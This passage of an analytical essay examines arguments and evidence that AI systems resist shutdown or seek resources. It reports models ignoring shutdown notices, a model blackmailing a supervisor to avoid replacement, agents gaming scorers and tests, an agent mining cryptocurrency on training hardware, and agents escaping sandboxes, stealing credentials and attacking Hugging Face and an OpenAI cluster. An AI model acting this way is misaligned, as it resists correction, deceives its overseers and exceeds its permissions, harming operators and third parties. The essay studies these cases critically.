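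Thornley's own solution, proposed in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is to train agents that have "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. For example, a POST agent that computes digits of pi would prefer a 10-day run with more digits to a 10-day run with fewer, and likewise for two 30-day runs. But it would have no preference between a 10-day run and a 30-day run.

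A gap in the machine's preferences is different from indifference. If the machine were indifferent between the two runs, one extra digit in the longer run would make it prefer that one. With a gap, it would still have no preference after such a small improvement, just as someone torn between becoming a doctor and becoming a musician would hardly decide because of an extra £10 a year.

Suppose disabling the off switch takes a day. The machine then gets 9 days of digits instead of 10 if the run lasts 10 days, and 29 instead of 30 if it lasts 30. Disabling the switch leaves it with fewer digits for every running time, so a machine that compares only runs of equal length has no reason to do it. Thornley's forum post *The Shutdown Problem* calls the underlying principle Timestep Dominance and proposes training agents by giving them less reward when they repeatedly choose runs of the same length.

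Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of training in small grid worlds where agents collect coins. The agents learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible for each length of game, and showed almost no preference between lengths. Thorstad thinks this reduces performance too much, because an agent that can make the game longer by pressing a button will still choose the short game about half the time, even when the long one offers far more coins. That would be a serious fault in a robot that has to recharge itself, but it matters much less for a program whose owner decides how long it runs.

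Incomplete preferences address a machine's motive to resist interference, but not its motive to compete for hardware. In a run of any given length, the machine would still compute more digits with 16 times the chips. If it also ignored how likely each running time was, as Thornley intends, the threat of being switched off would not deter it from trying to take those chips. That threat is a large part of what would deter an ordinary maximiser with a poor chance of success.

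### Models that ignored a shutdown notice

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested in 2025 whether language models would let a shutdown interrupt their work. According to Thorstad, researchers gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

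Those models had not been told to put the shutdown first. When the researchers told them to comply, the rate of resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if doing so interfered with its task lowered its rate to 67%. It still resisted 2% of the time when told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued that the models were confused about their instructions. The team ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. The model complied 7% of the time at first, and 84% when told in advance to allow a shutdown. It complied in all 1,000 runs once the team told it clearly that shutdown mattered more than the maths and explained how to comply. It did so even when told that a newer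 model would replace it. With the same instructions, neither o3 nor o4-mini tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

Gemini's written reasoning also suggested confusion. In a third of the runs where it failed to comply at first, that reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. When the shutdown came after the maths was finished, all three models complied every time.

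That last result is good evidence against a general drive to survive, but the coffee argument predicts it too, because shutdown no longer gets in the way once the coffee is on the table. A system with an open-ended objective never finishes, so shutdown would always get in the way. One commenter on the DeepMind post objects that the models may have recognised shutdown as an obstacle but given more weight to a clear instruction. A member of the team replies that goals people can set and override in plain language are much less dangerous than goals a model carries from one task to the next. The reply is convincing about these models, provided that whoever writes the instructions anticipates the conflict. The DeepMind team doesn't claim that its wording would work elsewhere, and it found that Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than its own.

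Unclear instructions less easily explain the results of an experiment by Anthropic. Thorstad describes a version in which Claude 4 was given fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Another commenter on the DeepMind post quotes Anthropic's report that most models still resorted to blackmail without an explicit goal, even when the replacement system had the same goals as they did. Anthropic suspected a mixture of self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the set-up.

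### Results from 2026

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, (2026) tested seven newer models on more ordinary work. They took recordings of software engineering tasks, inserted a message telling the model to stop, and observed its response. The model could check a digital signature to see whether the message came from its trusted operator. Across 63,000 tests, models failed to stop in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each failed in at most 0.3% of cases on any set.

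The table gives results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. For the last column, the researchers hid a stop message in a file or query result that the model read while working, so the correct response was to carry on.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check available | Stopped for a hidden message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
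| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the stop messages it couldn't verify, but ignored none of the ones it could verify. This looks more like caution about forged messages than an attempt to keep running. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed most genuine stop requests, but it also obeyed most of the requests hidden in files, so anyone able to plant a file could have halted its work.

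Doubt about the sender doesn't explain every failure. In 61% of the failures on recordings of real developers' conversations, the model had already confirmed that the request was genuine. Some of these failures were mild, such as when a model agreed to stop but chose an option to postpone. In about a quarter of all failures on these recordings, the model's stated reason was that the task came first. In tests without the signature check, the message that models most often ignored was a warning that they had used 95% of their computing budget and must stop. In one of the tests with a check, Kimi K3 responded to this warning by writing that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

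These rates aren't comparable with Palisade's, because a model could fail here just by carrying on, while Palisade's models had to get past a shutdown script. Biyani and colleagues also point out that their method doesn't cover attempts to prevent a request from being made, so an agent that talked its operator out of asking would count as fully compliant. The models were pursuing only tasks that people had given them, and Biyani and colleagues warn that a system with misaligned goals from its training might resist more.

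## Whether a system would pursue one goal at any cost

The newer models in the shutdown tests usually stopped work when a trusted operator told them to, even if a task was unfinished. Piper's system does whatever best serves one sentence (premise 2) and gives no weight to anything the sentence leaves out (premise 4). Both assumptions were easy to make when people pictured an AI system as a program that maximises a formula. They need more defence for a system that has learned from human writing and human ratings.

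### What an objective leaves out

Piper's 2022 guide relies on a remark that Stuart Russell made on Edge.org in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). Russell describes a system that optimises a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them, where k is smaller than n. Such a system will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable, as King Midas did when he got exactly what he had asked for.

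Suppose a forecasting computer and a city share a supply of 100 megawatts. The computer gets x megawatts and the city gets the rest. People care about both the accuracy of the forecast and the electricity left for the city, but the system's objective includes only the accuracy. More power means more samples, so the forecast's error in percentage points falls with the square root of the power:

error = 10 / √x

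The forecast's error is 2 points with 25 megawatts, about 1.1 with 81, and 1 with 100. A system scored only on accuracy takes all 100, even though the last 19 megawatts reduce the error by only about a tenth of a point and might have run the hospitals. The city loses power because its electricity could improve the forecast, and the system's score doesn't depend on what happens to the city.

Now suppose the designers remember the city and add w points to the score for each megawatt it keeps:

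score = −10/√x + w × (100 − x)

The best x is the point where one more megawatt improves the forecast by as much as it lowers the city's part of the score. That gives x = (5/w)^(2/3), up to the limit of 100.

| Weight on the city (w) | Computer gets | City gets | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 MW | 0 MW | 1 point |
| 0.005 | 100 MW | 0 MW | 1 point |
| 0.04 | 25 MW | 75 MW | 2 points |
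| 0.32 | 6.25 MW | 93.75 MW | 4 points |

With a weight of 0.005 on the city, the city still gets nothing, so some concern for people isn't enough. But the designers don't need to find the perfect weight, since anything from 0.04 to 0.32 leaves the city with at least three-quarters of the supply.

Russell says the extreme result happens "often", which leaves room for exceptions. If the computer in the example had its own dam and no access to the city's supply, it would have no reason to touch the city's electricity, whatever its objective left out. The extreme result requires a resource that both the system and people use, a system able to take it, and a score that keeps rising as the system takes more. Piper's scenario meets all three conditions. The example also assumes that somebody wrote the system's goal down as a formula, and many critics doubt that advanced systems will get their goals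 that way.

### Systems that understand what people mean

Russell later gave an example much like Piper's. People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and within weeks it has given every living person tumours so that it can test treatments on all of them.

Thorstad tried this on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that he describes as far from the best available. He asked it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. He then asked if it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research. Although his instruction, like Russell's, had not ruled out harming people, the model refused, replying that its goal would be to end suffering and save lives.

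*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) builds a broader argument on this kind of understanding. A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. The paper's main example is a simulated town called Smallville. Each character starts with a written backstory that includes a job, relationships and goals. The program records what the character observes and passes the important memories to the language model, which writes a plan for the next day. People can give such an agent a goal in English, so there is no formula to get wrong, and they can read the stored text to find out what the agent is trying to do.

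This is a serious objection to Piper's scenario as she tells it. When someone asks in ordinary language for a high-confidence estimate of a number, a current language model can work out that they don't want to die for the answer, which would also be useless once everyone was dead.

The usual reply is that a system can understand a value without caring about it, just as a burglar knows that the owner wants to keep the television. Thorstad's test can't distinguish a model that cares about patients from one that has only learned which answers people approve of, because both would refuse. His second question also named the harm, which made it easy to reject. A harder test would give a model a long task in which a harmful step was useful and nobody pointed out the harm. Studies of models that cheat on tests come closer to this.

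Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves report a small case of understanding without the right motive. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early language model, to give helpful answers to harmless questions. When somebody asked it how to steal without getting caught, it explained how. The model had learned from vast amounts of text, much of which must have treated theft as wrong, but it had apparently learned to help even when helping did harm.

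The reply shows only that a system can understand what people want without being motivated to do it. In a language agent, understanding and motive are closely linked, because the same model interprets the instruction and writes the plan. For the agent to know what people want and work against it, the model would need some other motive, which would most likely come from training.

### From typed goals to learned goals

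In reinforcement learning, developers let a system attempt a task, score the result, and adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe two ways this can go wrong. In reward misspecification, the score favours the wrong behaviour, as it did for the simulated creatures that grew into tall poles instead of learning to jump. In goal misgeneralisation, the score favours the right behaviour, but the system learns a goal that matches it only in training, as could happen with the coin in CoinRun. One program learned to collect apples, avoid monsters and pick up shields for protection, and it kept collecting shields where there were no monsters.

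When a system's goals come from training, the danger no longer depends on how a user words a request. A user might set a limited goal, such as a good-enough estimate, and the system might use the request to pursue a different one. Writers disagree about what that other goal would be, and computing power would matter for a different reason in each case.

Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, thought that goal might be high scores. In her report *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), she imagines a company that uses human ratings to train one model on a wide range of computer tasks. The raters can judge only what they see, and they sometimes make mistakes. When a worse answer looks better to them, the model gets a higher rating for giving it, so training strengthens the habit of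 choosing answers that look good. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention a small real case, in which a robot arm meant to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be holding the ball.

A model that pursued scores would behave well as long as people controlled the scoring. If it could take over the computers that record its scores, it would no longer need anyone's approval, and people who could take those computers back would be a threat. It would need those computers and the ones it runs on, and more computing power would help it plan and defend the takeover. Cotra's conclusion depends on developers taking no special measures against this, as her title suggests, and on the model learning to pursue the score itself, which Turner's essay on reward gives a reason to doubt. The robot arm learned a trick that earned approval, but this is not evidence that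 it had any goal concerning its scores.

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne reach a similar conclusion with a more theoretical argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how well things are going in the world. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. The agent's past experience fits equally well with its reward being the number on the box or whatever number the camera reads. It could test which is true by putting a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If this gets it a reward of 1, its best plan is to keep the paper in view for as long as possible and stop anyone from removing it.

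Although the reward in this example can't go above 1, the agent would still benefit from more resources, because the probability that nothing ever disturbs the camera can always rise a little further. More guards, spare parts and electricity would help, as would more computers to look for threats. This is Bostrom's argument about endless checking, and a slight drawback to further precautions could stop the agent in the same way. Cohen and colleagues also assume that the agent plans rationally to get reward over the long term, but it is disputed whether systems trained with today's methods would do so.

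Bad generalisation could give a system a more direct interest in hardware. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that a system rewarded for reaching a goal is also rewarded for using reliable means to reach it, and so may come to value the means for their own sake. That seems to have happened with the shields, and they worry that it could happen with power. Computing power is an even simpler case. Suppose developers train a forecasting agent on tasks where it can rent extra machines, and it nearly always scores better when it does. The developers can't tell from the scores whether the agent wants good forecasts or machines. If it wants machines and is later given an unlimited budget, it would keep renting them long after the forecast had stopped improving. The diminishing returns of sampling wouldn't matter to it, because its goal would be to have more machines.

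Thorstad replies that the known cases of bad generalisation involve very simple systems. A program that has only played a game with keys and chests may learn to hoard keys and ignore the chests. He argues that a model trained on nearly every area of human knowledge is less likely to do this, and GPT-4o readily explained to him why hoarding the keys would be a mistake. Variety in training seems to help, but it doesn't always solve the problem, even in small games. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a program that learned to go to the upper right corner of a maze, where the cheese usually was, instead of to the cheese. It still did so to some extent after researchers had put the cheese in other places during training.

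Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think it is a mistake to expect an AI system to have any particular goal. In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a superintelligence that cares about "a hundred or ten thousand or ten million strange things", none of which is best satisfied by happy, free humans. It would seek more powerful computers to think of better ways to get what it wants. They add that a system resembling a language model might also have many preferences about its own internal states, and that satisfying those as fully as possible could require bigger computers.

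Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers are unlikely to get an AI that cares about people by racing ahead with current methods, though they don't claim that such an AI is impossible. However, the more goals a system has, the harder it is to believe that none of them concerns people, especially if it has learned from human writing and human approval. In the example of the shared power supply, the system would then give people a weight above zero, and the question would be whether that weight was nearer to 0.005 or 0.04. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on the concern for people being absent or very weak, and the unpredictability of learned goals is as much a reason for uncertainty about this as for pessimism.

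### Goals without maximising

A system with a badly learned goal would behave like the one in Piper's example only if it pursued that goal very consistently. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) accepts that, for many possible goals, a true maximiser would have a reason to control everything useful. But no physical machine can be a true maximiser, because working out the best possible action takes too much computation. Real systems, which Grace calls pseudo-agents, tend to push towards some result in some circumstances.

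Grace places systems on a spectrum, with an ordinary thermostat at one end. A thermostat that opens and closes the windows intelligently is further along. One that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, paying for research and building a mining empire is near the other end. A machine can be useful without being near that end. It could, for example, tidy a house by following a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". None of these rules would lead it to invent a strange new way to tidy, or to rewrite itself to pursue tidiness with more determination.

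Grace argues that buyers may prefer machines that are not maximisers, meaning systems that pursue one goal at any cost. If maximisers tend to have terrible side effects when their goals are slightly wrong, they should also have smaller ones that annoy their owners. Employers, similarly, often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. Grace concedes that the market would still favour more agency than is good for society, since some of the harm would fall on people other than the buyer.

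Omohundro expected that a system able to rewrite itself would remove its own inconsistencies and so become more like a maximiser. Grace doubts that this would go smoothly. For example, a system might prefer apples to bananas, be indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. If it noticed the problem with oranges and pears and decided to value them equally, its preferences would still be circular, because it would still prefer apples to bananas and pears to apples. Grace isn't sure how common such failed repairs would be.

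A system that pursues its goal most of the time, but not at any cost, could be very unlikely to complete a plan as long as the one in Piper's story. Suppose a takeover needs 1,000 steps, and at each step the system has a 99% chance of acting to further its goal and a 1% chance of doing something more ordinary, such as reporting its plan to its owner. If the lapses are independent and a single one ruins the plan, the plan succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. A real system might recover from some lapses, or be so committed to its goal that it hardly ever lapsed.

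Grace describes one safe future in which most of the demand is for systems like GPT and DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. That description fits current AI less well, because companies have since put a lot of effort into agents that plan and carry out long tasks. These agents are closer to the goal-directed end of Grace's spectrum, but an agent that works on a piece of software all day doesn't necessarily value working software above everything else.

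Grace also questions how bad a learned goal would be. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile, because leaving out one of them, such as the dislike of boredom, could produce a terrible future. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks very wrong. But programs that learn to draw faces from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might make that mistake, much as a person listing human values might leave out the dislike of boredom.

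This is a good reply to Russell's remark about missing variables. A designer who writes a formula may forget the city's power supply, while a system that learns from millions of examples is more likely to misjudge slightly how much the power supply matters. The city's power supply could survive an error of that size. Grace allows for one major exception: if a system hides its real goals during training, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, those goals could be almost anything.

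### Whether an intelligent system would question its goal

Piper's system is intelligent enough to plan human extinction but does not evaluate whether a more confident estimate is worth it. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for this, because it holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. They find the orthogonality thesis plausible for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. But a program with only that skill, such as a chess program, considers only the game. To threaten humanity, it would have to consider things outside the game, such as its power supply, its opponents and the wider world. Müller and Cannon regard this ability to change the frame of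 a problem as a mark of general intelligence, and think a system that had it could also reflect on its goal. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win.

Müller and Cannon give the example of an imaginary super-program for the board game Go. According to the usual argument, the program can work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it apparently can't conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go. They see no good reason why the program could reach the first two conclusions but not the third.

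The mathematician Olle Häggström agrees that a superintelligent system could consider such thoughts, but in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021), he denies that it would have to accept them. A more intelligent system is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. If "better" means "more games won" to the Go program, then "it is better not to kill everyone, other things being equal" is false too. Häggström imagines the program answering "Yes, but so what" if someone pointed out that killing everyone breaks the Ten Commandments.

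The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't abandon its goal for a worthier one. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal would always have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, not simply to maximise them. He admits that this is slightly circular, since it assumes that a system can have a fixed final goal.

The answer could also fail if there are objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and if knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims, and Häggström doubts that they all hold. Even if they did, people might not be safe. Bostrom has considered the possibility that only pleasure has moral value, in which case a perfectly moral machine might replace humans with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

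Bales and colleagues point out that some people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without ever going through the moral self-examination that Müller and Cannon describe. These people had general intelligence, so having it doesn't guarantee good goals.

Häggström's reply rebuts the claim that Piper's system is impossible, but it is much less relevant to whether training would produce one, because his paperclip maximiser has a single, perfectly clear goal by definition. He thinks people are willing to change their goals because they are confused about what they want. A model trained on thousands of different tasks may well have goals that are unclear in the same way. It might then weigh one aim against another as people do, which would make it less predictable than a maximiser but also less likely to sacrifice everything else for one goal.

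### Carlsmith's chain of premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimates the risk up to 2070 by giving odds for each of six premises. His argument doesn't rely on the idea of a maximiser or require one system to take over the world alone. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand what gaining power over people would allow them to do.

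The table gives the probabilities as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report them. Each one assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | about 0.5 together with premise 2, as his total implies |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 0.40 |
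| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage in total | 0.65 |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 0.40 |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 0.95 |

The last four numbers multiply to about 10%, and including the first two premises lowers the result to about 5%. That estimate covers every way the premises could come true, and Piper's scenario would be only one of many. Such systems might seek kinds of power other than computing power, and people could lose control of the future without anyone releasing a pathogen.

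Most objections to single-minded pursuit apply to premises 3 and 4. If language models readily learn what people care about and act on it, safe systems may not be much harder to build than dangerous ones. If trained systems are weak pseudo-agents, fewer of them will seek power on such a damaging scale. Because the probabilities are multiplied together, halving those of premises 3, 4 and 5 reduces the risk from the last four steps from about 10% to about 1.2%.

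Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents make premises 3 and 5 much less likely and premise 4 somewhat less likely, and that the risk of catastrophe, if human-level AI arrives, should fall by about a factor of ten. Carlsmith called his original estimate of the overall risk by 2070 highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

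## What AI systems have done when more computing power or access was in reach

Carlsmith had to guess how likely AI systems were to seek power in ways nobody intended. By 2026, several real systems had taken or used resources nobody had given them, and researchers had begun to measure how often models do this in tests. Such a case supports Piper's scenario only if the system gained something that helped with its task and no more ordinary explanation fits equally well.

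An early case is the AI Scientist, a machine-learning research program that the Tokyo company Sakana AI released in 2024. Its makers set a time limit on its experiments. When an experiment ran too long, the program tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. A longer limit would have given the experiment more compute and helped it finish. But programmers often respond to a timeout by raising the limit, and the program's language model had learned from a lot of their code, so it may have treated the limit as an ordinary setting to change.

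### ROME and the cryptocurrency mining

ROME is an AI agent for software work that a team at Alibaba trained partly by reinforcement learning. The agent ran commands in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and automatic tests scored the results. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical paper on ROME by Weixun Wang and colleagues, reports that during training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall detected a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder. But the violations kept coming back, and the training records showed that they occurred during episodes in which the agent was running code.

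The agent used GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, to mine cryptocurrency. It also opened a connection that would let an outside computer control an Alibaba server. No one prompted it to do either, and its tasks didn't require it.

The agent mined cryptocurrency on chips that Alibaba had already set aside for training, and didn't acquire any more. The mining diverted capacity from that training and raised its cost, which is nearly the opposite of taking computing power to do a job better. Mining could have served a task only if the agent had spent the proceeds on something useful. The paper's account of the episode mentions no such purchase, no amount mined and no reasoning in which the agent gave the mining a purpose.

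The paper calls these events "instrumental side effects" of training. The two terms don't fit together well, because an agent takes an instrumental action to help with a goal, while a side effect need not help with anything. The evidence fits a side effect better. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever an agent did in the episodes that scored well, even actions that contributed nothing. If the agent mined coins in an episode and still passed the tests, training could have reinforced the mining along with the useful work. Criminals often use hijacked cloud servers for mining, so the model may also have learned the pattern from text about such attacks. Or it may have installed software with a hidden mining program. The paper reports that the agent started the steps that led to the traffic, but that doesn't quite rule out hidden software.

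Whatever the cause, the agent went well beyond its task on real hardware, and a firewall flagged the activity before the people running the training noticed it. The team then wrote example tasks that contained security traps, along with safe ways to complete them, for use in later training. Even if this training stops the mining, it won't show whether the agent ever had a drive to gain resources in Omohundro's sense.

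### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents left a much fuller record of their reasons than ROME did. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Cotra also wrote the 2022 report in which a hypothetical model seizes the computers that record its scores.

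OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of hidden data as proof. An estimated 30% to 40% of the exercises couldn't be solved this way because the weakness didn't give enough access. The creators of ExploitGym had not intended this, and nobody told the agents about it.

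OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and nearly all the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

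Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the hidden data for any exercise without doing it, so they didn't need Hugging Face to find the answers. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check the record of their actions and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI had not included that check, so the agents could have handed in their answers and passed. Instead, hundreds of them worked for days on ways to fool the scorer, hoping that data stored at Hugging Face would show how it worked.

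Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning when they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
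| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents acted mainly to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly to find solutions or records. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the classification carefully, so small differences between the rows mean little.

### Infrastructure and general capability

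The agents in Piper's tradition want more computing power. The table has no row for that, and these agents didn't pass because they lacked information and access, not processing speed. In the closest match, two-thirds of the joining agents expressed a wish for shared infrastructure or credentials.

The agents also acted on this wish outside Hugging Face. They built tools for reaching the internet through someone else's cloud workspace and shared them on the board. Towards the end of the period, they gained administrator rights over the software that carried their messages, though Wijk and colleagues aren't sure whether the agents ever used them. One agent reasoned that gaining generic capabilities could be useful to its peers. Collecting access before having a definite use for it is the kind of behaviour that Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts.

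Cotra reads the incident this way in *Ajeya Cotra*, a September 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. She says that the agents did many things for "broad, opportunistic, instrumental convergence-type reasons", without a specific account of how each would help them cheat. Her best example is the effort they put into getting better internet access. She says that a year earlier, a typical agent that cheated on a programming task edited the tests so that its code would pass, which took minutes. The most ambitious cases that METR had described before went on for hours, while the projects in this incident ran for days and some would have needed longer.

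Some of the agents' behavior may have been less strategic. Many joined whatever project was under way without working out whether it would help them. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, compares this to people joining a riot, and Cotra agrees that it was a little like that. The agents may have learned the habit in training. According to Cotra, OpenAI wrote in its report on the incident that it had trained its agents to work together, and that some training runs had rewarded attempts to break out of a sandbox or attack infrastructure. An agent trained this way might attack infrastructure because it had been rewarded for doing so before, like the program that kept collecting shields it no longer needed.

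Cotra thinks the agents acted out of both habit and planning. She argues that no training run could have rewarded the whole plan, because the agents had never attacked Hugging Face in training. This is a good argument about the plan, which the agents put together from what they had read about the scorer, but a weaker one about their interest in infrastructure, which training had reportedly rewarded. The difference between habit and planning may not matter much for Piper's scenario, because a system that gathers access out of habit could still end up with a lot of it. But its behaviour would be harder to predict from its goal.

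### Agents with nothing to lose

An agent given an impossible exercise had almost no chance of passing honestly, so it lost almost nothing if an attempt to cheat failed. These agents therefore had a reason to try almost anything, unlike a system that is already 99% sure of its answer. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure went beyond the exercise, then wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

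Some agents also thought they were certain to fail because they had already seen the answer the group had calculated. They believed the scorer would find it in their records and disqualify them, and they called this being "poisoned". Coordinating agents recruited poisoned agents, and agents with little of their computing budget left, for experiments that could ruin the volunteer's exercise but would give the others information. One agent with a large budget left agreed because its own utility was "maybe already near zero". Another refused, putting the risk to its own submission at perhaps 20% and the chance of the group learning anything useful at below 5%.

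Several agents used these calculations to justify giving up their own continued operation, even though the calculations look like the reasoning of a maximiser. Many gave up their chances for other agents, most of which ran on the same model, whereas Omohundro had expected each copy of a system to keep trying to preserve itself. Patel suggests that training might have given groups of agents a shared reward, which would make helping the group worthwhile. If so, wanting to keep running is less basic than the theory implies, but a group of agents could be much harder to stop than any one of them.

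Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the agent behaved this way more because the tasks were impossible than because they involved hacking. She mentions a biology task, described by OpenAI, in which a tool the agent needed was missing or broken, and the agent again broke out of its sandbox and cheated. Settling the question would require running the same model on various possible and impossible tasks, but OpenAI has closed the main model to everyone, including its own researchers.

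### Where people came into it

The agents knew that their actions were not allowed, but this seldom stopped them. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, but none of them did. One agent decided to stay out of the attack because it was malicious. Another kept using stolen credentials but chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's servers. A third proposed to the group that it email a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person.

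The agents also didn't resist being stopped. Most of those on the board stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, probably because something outside their control ended their runs, and the transcripts contain no sign that they expected it. When Hugging Face cancelled the credentials of those that remained, some noted that they had lost access and waited, or told the others. The agents weren't planning for people to interfere, because they hardly thought about people.

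Cotra doesn't find this very reassuring. The agents got their idea of the scorer from a published paper. She thinks that if the paper had described human reviewers, the agents would probably have tried just as ambitiously to deceive humans. Nobody has tested this, but the same models talk with people every day and clearly know a lot about them.

In a later episode, AI agents came closer to seizing computing hardware. Patel quotes OpenAI's report as saying that between 13 and 19 July, agents gained full administrative access to a research cluster, a group of linked computers, inside OpenAI. Cotra understands from the same report that the agents used this access to replace the programs they had to break into with easier ones. Their activity was so conspicuous that OpenAI soon shut them down. The agents therefore seem to have used their brief control of the cluster to pass the test rather than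 to run larger calculations.

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues ended on 13 July and doesn't cover that episode. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their text, but they say they note every removal that was important to their conclusions. They add in a footnote that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction.

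A bigger weakness is that the researchers had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They checked what they could, but they can't rule out that it misled them. The account of the agents' motives depends much more on the model's reading than the number of messages or the finding that the attack happened. The researchers' agreement with OpenAI also excluded the questions of how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

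### Tests of resource-seeking

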